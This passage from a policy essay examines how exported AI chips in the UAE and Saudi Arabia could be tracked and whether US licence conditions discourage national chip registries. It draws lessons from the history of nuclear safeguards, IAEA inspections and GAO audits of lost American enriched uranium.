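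Suppose the shipping list has 75,000 chips, the Emirati list has 90,000, and 72,000 appear on both. Together the lists contain 93,000 different chips. The formula gives an estimated total of 93,750, so about 750 chips are probably on neither list.

The estimate works only if a chip's absence from one list does not make it more likely to be absent from the other. Smugglers try to keep chips off both lists, so the true number of missing chips could be higher than the estimate. And if Washington and Abu Dhabi both copied G42's inventory, their lists would match perfectly even if the inventory was wrong. The registrar must therefore collect its own data at the border and in the data centres.

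The third country would also want to have inspectors it trusts choose some of the serial numbers and see the chips running. It would need advance notice of changes to the reporting rules, so that a decision like the one BIS made in July could not suddenly end part of the record. China would probably insist on inspectors from an international body, since it is the main target of the American controls and would not accept a record kept by BIS.

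The EOCN has some experience of a system like this. Under the 2022 Cabinet resolution, it prepares the UAE's annual declaration of imports and exports of chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and supervises visits by international inspectors. Other countries do not have to trust that the office is independent, because the inspectors work for an international organisation, but no such organisation exists for AI chips.

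### Whether US conditions stopped a registry

According to the displacement argument, American monitoring makes Gulf governments less likely to build their own registries. Neither the UAE's trade-control law nor the Saudi draft, as CMS describes it, creates a registry of AI chips. A ministry could still be keeping a list under another law or without publicizing it, so the absence of a public registry does not prove that none exists.

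The best evidence for displacement is that the UAE left AI chips off its new control list when it easily could have included them. The Cabinet approved the list on 4 November 2025, two weeks before the United States approved the chips for G42. The March 2026 meeting also fits the argument, because the two governments discussed monitoring the chips as a task for G42, and their published account does not mention an Emirati inventory.

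But officials adapting a foreign list may simply never have considered AI chips, let alone decided that the Americans were already counting them. The Cabinet describes the UAE list as a way to implement internationally agreed controls, and its text seems to borrow heavily from the European Union's. One note refers to the authorities of the "Member State" where an exporter is based, a term that doesn't fit the UAE.

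The Saudi draft is evidence against displacement. CST published it seven months before the United States announced its conditions for Humain. American licensing was already in force by then, so the timing is not conclusive, but the draft's main purpose was to attract foreign governments and companies by letting them remain under their own law. A government willing to give up that much control for investment probably would not have demanded a list of every chip.

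Displacement would look more likely if countries that buy the same chips without special conditions, such as Britain or Japan, had built registries and the Gulf states had not. But national registries still appear mainly in researchers' proposals for future treaties, which suggests that few governments have built one.

On this evidence, the Gulf states would probably not have built a registry by now even without the American conditions. The conditions may still make one less likely in future, especially if G42's system works well enough to satisfy Emirati ministers. There would be stronger evidence that the conditions displace national registries if a ministry dropped a registry plan because Washington already had the data, or if a licence condition stopped G42 from sharing its reports with the Emirati government.

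## What happened when nuclear exporters set the accounting rules

In the 1950s, countries that bought American reactors and nuclear fuel had to let American inspectors check them. Most of these countries now keep national accounts of their nuclear material, and international inspectors check the accounts. This history is the best support for the view that an exporter's rules can be the first stage of a national registry. But a treaty made the national accounts compulsory, and the American conditions alone might not have produced them.

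### The handover from American inspectors to the IAEA

The United States launched its Atoms for Peace programme in December 1953, when no international body could inspect a reactor. It therefore wrote its own checks, called safeguards, into its agreement with each buyer. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described these checks in testimony as an interim measure that let the programme start without undue delay (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965). From 1956, the agreements also required the two governments to consult on handing the checks over to an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened the following year.

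Japan was the first buyer to switch to IAEA inspection. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, Japan proposed the switch in 1958 and the United States agreed once the agency was ready. In September 1963 the two countries and the IAEA signed a three-party agreement that put all American nuclear plants and fuel in Japan under IAEA inspection. By April 1965, 12 countries had such agreements.

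Seaborg argued that an international system would be more efficient and objective than separate bilateral ones. He added that neither the United States nor any other country could by itself prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because buyers would soon have other suppliers.

According to Fischer, every American partner except Japan at first objected strenuously to having the IAEA take over the checks. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and worried that the IAEA might send nationals of hostile countries. They gave in because they still depended on American supplies and many of their agreements were coming up for amendment. Israel's agreement, for example, was due to expire in April 1965. When Israel asked for a ten-year extension, the new terms provided for a prompt request to the IAEA to take over. The United States will have a similar opportunity in April 2027, when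 G42's permission to buy chips without licences expires.

The objections partly support the displacement argument, because they show that buyers had grown comfortable with a supplier's checks and wanted to keep them. However, the buyers were resisting unfamiliar foreign inspectors, and nothing in Fischer's account suggests that American inspections had stopped them from keeping their own records. A Gulf government content with the present arrangements might likewise need a push from Washington before it built a registry.

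### How national accounts became compulsory

The three-party agreements changed who did the inspecting, but the checks still covered only particular plants and shipments. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever had supplied it.

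A committee of IAEA members then took eight months to agree on a model for these safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, which the agency's board approved in 1971. It requires each state to run its own system of accounting and control. The system must measure material received, shipped or lost, check differences between the shipper's and receiver's figures, and include physical inventories. The IAEA later explained that the basic idea was for a national organisation in each country to lay the foundations for international safeguards.

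Compulsory national accounting systems therefore came last, after supplier and international inspections. Some countries had probably kept good accounts for years, since plant operators needed them. But the general duty to keep them came from a treaty that covered the whole country. Suppliers' conditions had been narrower because each supplier was concerned with its own exports.

The new agreements suspended the older IAEA safeguards on individual plants and shipments. If the supplier was a party to the old agreement, it had to consent first. Under the model text, the suspension lasts only while the new agreement is in force, so the old safeguards could presumably resume if the new agreement ended. BIS's licence conditions for chips have no similar fallback.

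### What the suppliers kept

Suppliers gave up most routine inspections but kept some control over what happened to their exports. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) sets out the terms that US law requires in nuclear cooperation agreements. A buyer needs American consent to transfer material to anyone else, to enrich or reprocess it, and for where it stores material that could be used in weapons. If a country without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its material back. Officials told GAO that the United States had never used this right.

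Two other terms would make a large difference if BIS applied them to chips. First, safeguards on American nuclear material continue for as long as the buyer controls it, even if the cooperation agreement ends. But G42's reporting conditions probably ended in July 2026, while its chips were still running.

Second, a buyer without nuclear weapons must keep all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, including material from other suppliers. Most of the agreements also call on the buyer to maintain its own accounting system. A supplier can therefore directly require a national record as a condition of supply. The United States could do the same with a host-state chip registry, but no published term for G42 or Humain requires one.

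Suppliers track their rights through "obligations". Uranium that carries Australia's conditions, for example, is "Australian-obligated", and the conditions stay with it when it changes hands. GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016) explains how one batch can collect several obligations. Uranium mined in Australia, converted with Canadian technology, enriched in Europe and made into fuel in Japan could carry four.

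### One batch with two suppliers' conditions

Suppose a country holds 5,000 kilograms of uranium and reports to each supplier on the part that carries its conditions. The figures are invented.

| Stock | Held | Reported to Australia | Reported to Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined in Australia, converted in Canada | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Mined and converted in Canada | 2,000 kg | None | 2,000 kg |
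| No foreign conditions | 2,000 kg | None | None |
| Total | 5,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 3,000 kg |

If both suppliers have consent rights, the country needs permission from Australia and Canada to sell the first batch abroad. Both suppliers' reports are accurate, but adding them gives 4,000 kilograms. Because that sum counts the first batch twice and omits the uranium without conditions, only the country's own accounts give the right total.

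A chip registry could work the same way, with one row for each chip and a column for the conditions attached to it. Suppose an Emirati registrar lists 1,000 chips with American conditions, and Taiwan adds its own. The registrar would record both sets in each chip's row. If the United States later dropped its conditions, the registrar would delete them from the rows, and the chips would stay in the national count.

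Serial numbers would make suppliers' conditions easier to track for chips than for uranium. Uranium of the same type is interchangeable, so companies often swap obligations on paper without moving the material. GAO counted 817 swaps between American facilities from October 2003 to November 2015. Some facilities swapped more than they had in stock and carried negative balances for long periods. A chip registrar could avoid this by tying each condition to a chip's serial number until the supplier lifted the condition.

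The American system that records these obligations costs about $4 million a year to run. Some 420 companies and government bodies report to it, and it processes around a million transactions a year. A Gulf registry would cover far fewer operators, so its database should be affordable, although the $4 million probably excludes most of what companies spend preparing their reports.

### What the United States could not locate

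The United States had a good record of the nuclear material it had shipped abroad, but a poor one of what was still there. In 1992 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear exports, to report on the location and use of American highly enriched uranium. This is uranium with at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235, and it can be used in weapons. GAO later found that the NRC had verified the location of only 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500:

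1,160 ÷ 17,500 ≈ 6.6%

GAO's summary gives 17,500 kilograms as the amount exported, but its main text gives it as the amount still overseas in January 1993. The main text fits better with the NRC's later estimate that about 22,600 kilograms had gone to research and test reactors alone.

The low percentage partly reflects a short deadline. The NRC had 90 days, and it expected a thorough comparison to take several more months. Its estimates matched the partner's figures in 22 cases and differed in six. In eight others, the partner did not answer in time. The partners whose figures matched evidently held little of the uranium. The NRC said efforts to resolve the differences were under way, but officials told GAO that nobody had issued a further report.

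As early as 1982, GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* described the central tracking system as incomplete and inaccurate. By 2011, the system's officials considered it accurate for exports but warned against using it to estimate current stocks abroad. It did not record which foreign site held the material or whether a reactor had used it. Neither the NRC nor the Department of Energy could give GAO a current list of the material by country, site and quantity.

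Nearly all the cooperation agreements entitled the United States to inventory information on request, but it had not asked for it systematically. It compared balances every year with only five partners. The report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, which then covered 27 European countries, was one page. Australia showed that a supplier can keep much better accounts than the United States did. It compared its records with every partner each year and reported the results to its parliament.

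American officials also had no explicit right to check whether sites were secure, so they needed the buyer's permission. They made 55 visits from 1994 to 2010. Sites met international security guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21, and the results of the other seven are unknown. After 13 of the 21 visits where sites fell short, officials took five years or more to return.

In some cases, US agencies used a pending export licence to obtain a visit. BIS could do the same with Humain, which still needs licences.

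### The agencies' replies and the later counts

The Department of Energy, the NRC and the State Department generally disagreed with GAO's recommendations. They considered annual comparisons with every partner impractical and unwarranted, and they argued that IAEA safeguards already tracked the material. GAO replied that the IAEA does not record which supplier's conditions apply. The IAEA also keeps countries' inventories confidential unless the parties agree to share them.

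Both sides had reasonable arguments. The IAEA can check whether a country is diverting uranium to weapons without knowing who supplied it. But the United States needs a record of which uranium is American to check whether a buyer has kept its promises about that uranium. For the same reason, a Gulf chip registry would not automatically satisfy BIS unless it recorded American conditions and the host government agreed to share the results.

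The agencies also feared that buyers would demand the same information in return. Energy officials pointed out that a site-by-site exchange with Australia would require reports on a few Australian facilities but hundreds of American ones. Chip exports could raise a similar problem, because Humain also plans to buy chips for data centres in the United States, and the Saudi government might reasonably ask for an account of those chips.

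The State Department also objected on commercial grounds. It predicted that buyers would choose suppliers with less demanding conditions and that American influence would shrink as a result.

The NRC published a fuller count in January 2014. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US NRC releases report on the use of HEU in research reactors* (2014), it accounted for the 22,600 kilograms roughly as follows:

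| What happened to the uranium | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Returned to the United States | 7,700 |
| Still in 20 other countries | 6,100 |
| Diluted to low-enriched uranium | 4,300 |
| Used up in reactors | 2,400 |
| Diluted in processing waste | 500 |
| Records not reconciled | 1,600 |

The last row is about 7% of the total, a great improvement on 1993, but the two checks are not fully comparable. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Current Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Exports* (2014) left out uranium exported for purposes other than research and test reactors. It also relied heavily on paperwork. *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium* (Horn and Emche, 2015) describes how NRC staff compared nearly 1,700 export transactions and 1,400 import transactions with nearly 800 licences and amendments.

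Much of the uranium with unreconciled records may have been used in reactors decades ago rather than gone missing, but the amount is still concerning. At the minimum enrichment of 20%, 1,600 kilograms would originally have contained 320 kilograms of uranium-235. International guidelines call for the strictest protection starting at 5 kilograms, if the fuel is fresh.

The agencies acted on some of GAO's advice. According to GAO, the Department of Energy completed a first inventory of highly enriched uranium abroad in 2013. In 2015, GAO reported that there was still no such inventory for plutonium. The department had started one by June 2017 and expected it to take several years. As of September 2016, the agencies had not set up annual site-by-site reports or a central database of American material abroad.

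This history is strong evidence against relying only on the exporter's records. The United States lost track of material that could be used in bombs, even though it had a legal right to ask most buyers for their figures. Countries with IAEA safeguards, however, had national accounts that inspectors could check. If BIS lost track of chips in Abu Dhabi, no known Emirati registry could supply the missing information.

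### The 2009 US-UAE nuclear agreement

The UAE's nuclear programme already combines a supplier's conditions with national accounts of nuclear material. Under its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. Its nuclear regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, keeps the accounts and reports to the IAEA.

The UAE's agreement with the United States was one of the 27 in force when GAO did its study. All except the one with China and three from before 1978 provided for inventory reports to the other party on request. The UAE therefore has to give the United States figures on US-obligated material if asked, or let the IAEA provide them, but it keeps the inventory records itself.

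The agreement is weak evidence that American conditions cause countries to build national systems, because the UAE needed one anyway as a member of the NPT. But it has given Emirati officials experience of running one alongside American conditions. The embassy cites the nuclear programme as a reason to trust the UAE with AI chips. That argument would be more convincing if the country also kept a national account of the chips and allowed outside inspections.

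### How far the comparison holds for chips

The large number of chips is less of a problem than it seems, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors often have to measure liquids, gases and powders, which they can never do exactly. Fischer reports that in a 1967 trial at a reprocessing plant in New York State, the IAEA could not account for a little under 0.3% of the material that passed through. The same share of G42's 35,000 approved chips would be about 100, and a registrar could not put a shortage of that size down to measurement error. The Gulf may eventually have millions of chips, but most will probably be in a few very large data centres.

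Chips also become obsolete much faster than uranium. About 95% of the highly enriched uranium exports that the NRC reviewed took place before 1990, and staff were still trying to trace them more than 20 years later. A chip registrar could ignore most gaps in records that old, because operators would have scrapped the chips.

A Gulf registry could not develop as slowly as the nuclear system did. Almost ten years passed between the launch of Atoms for Peace and the three-party agreement with Japan, and the IAEA's board approved the model agreement more than seven years after that. Most chips now arriving in the Gulf will be out of use before a process that long could finish. A registrar would do better to start with new deliveries and add older chips where it can.

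Remote access is a more serious difference between chips and uranium. Someone who wants to make a bomb from safeguarded uranium has to remove it or misuse the plant, and inspectors may notice. A customer in another country can misuse a chip while it stays in its rack, and every inventory will still be correct.

American nuclear export conditions partly deal with misuse by covering what buyers make with the exports, such as plutonium from American fuel. BIS tried something similar with model weights in its January 2026 rule on chips for China. Inspectors can check for stolen plutonium by measuring how much a plant has left, but a similar check wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Tracking obligations could therefore work for chips, but a registry would need separate records of customers and how they use the hardware.

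The biggest difference is that no treaty or agency is ready to take over from BIS. American negotiators could plan for a handover in 1956 because governments were already setting up the IAEA. Its inspections expanded from 36 reactors in 11 countries in mid-1964 to 78 in 32 countries six years later. The IAEA attributes the start of this growth to the American decision to transfer safeguards.

The Soviet Union also helped by dropping its opposition to IAEA safeguards in 1963. In Fischer's view, it did so mainly because it was worried about West Germany's nuclear programme. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on counting AI chips.

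American aims also differ. In the 1960s the United States pressed reluctant buyers to accept international inspectors and opened several of its own reactors to those inspectors to show that the checks were reasonable. G42's monitoring system mainly serves Washington, and US officials have not publicly offered similar access to data centres in the United States.

The United States could still adopt a version of the 1956 consultation clause without waiting for a treaty. In Humain's next licence, or as part of renewing G42's approval, it could agree to consult the host government on moving the chip accounts to a national registry. This would not guarantee a handover, and the 1956 clause took seven years to produce one, but it would give a Gulf ministry a formal reason to ask what the accounts contain.
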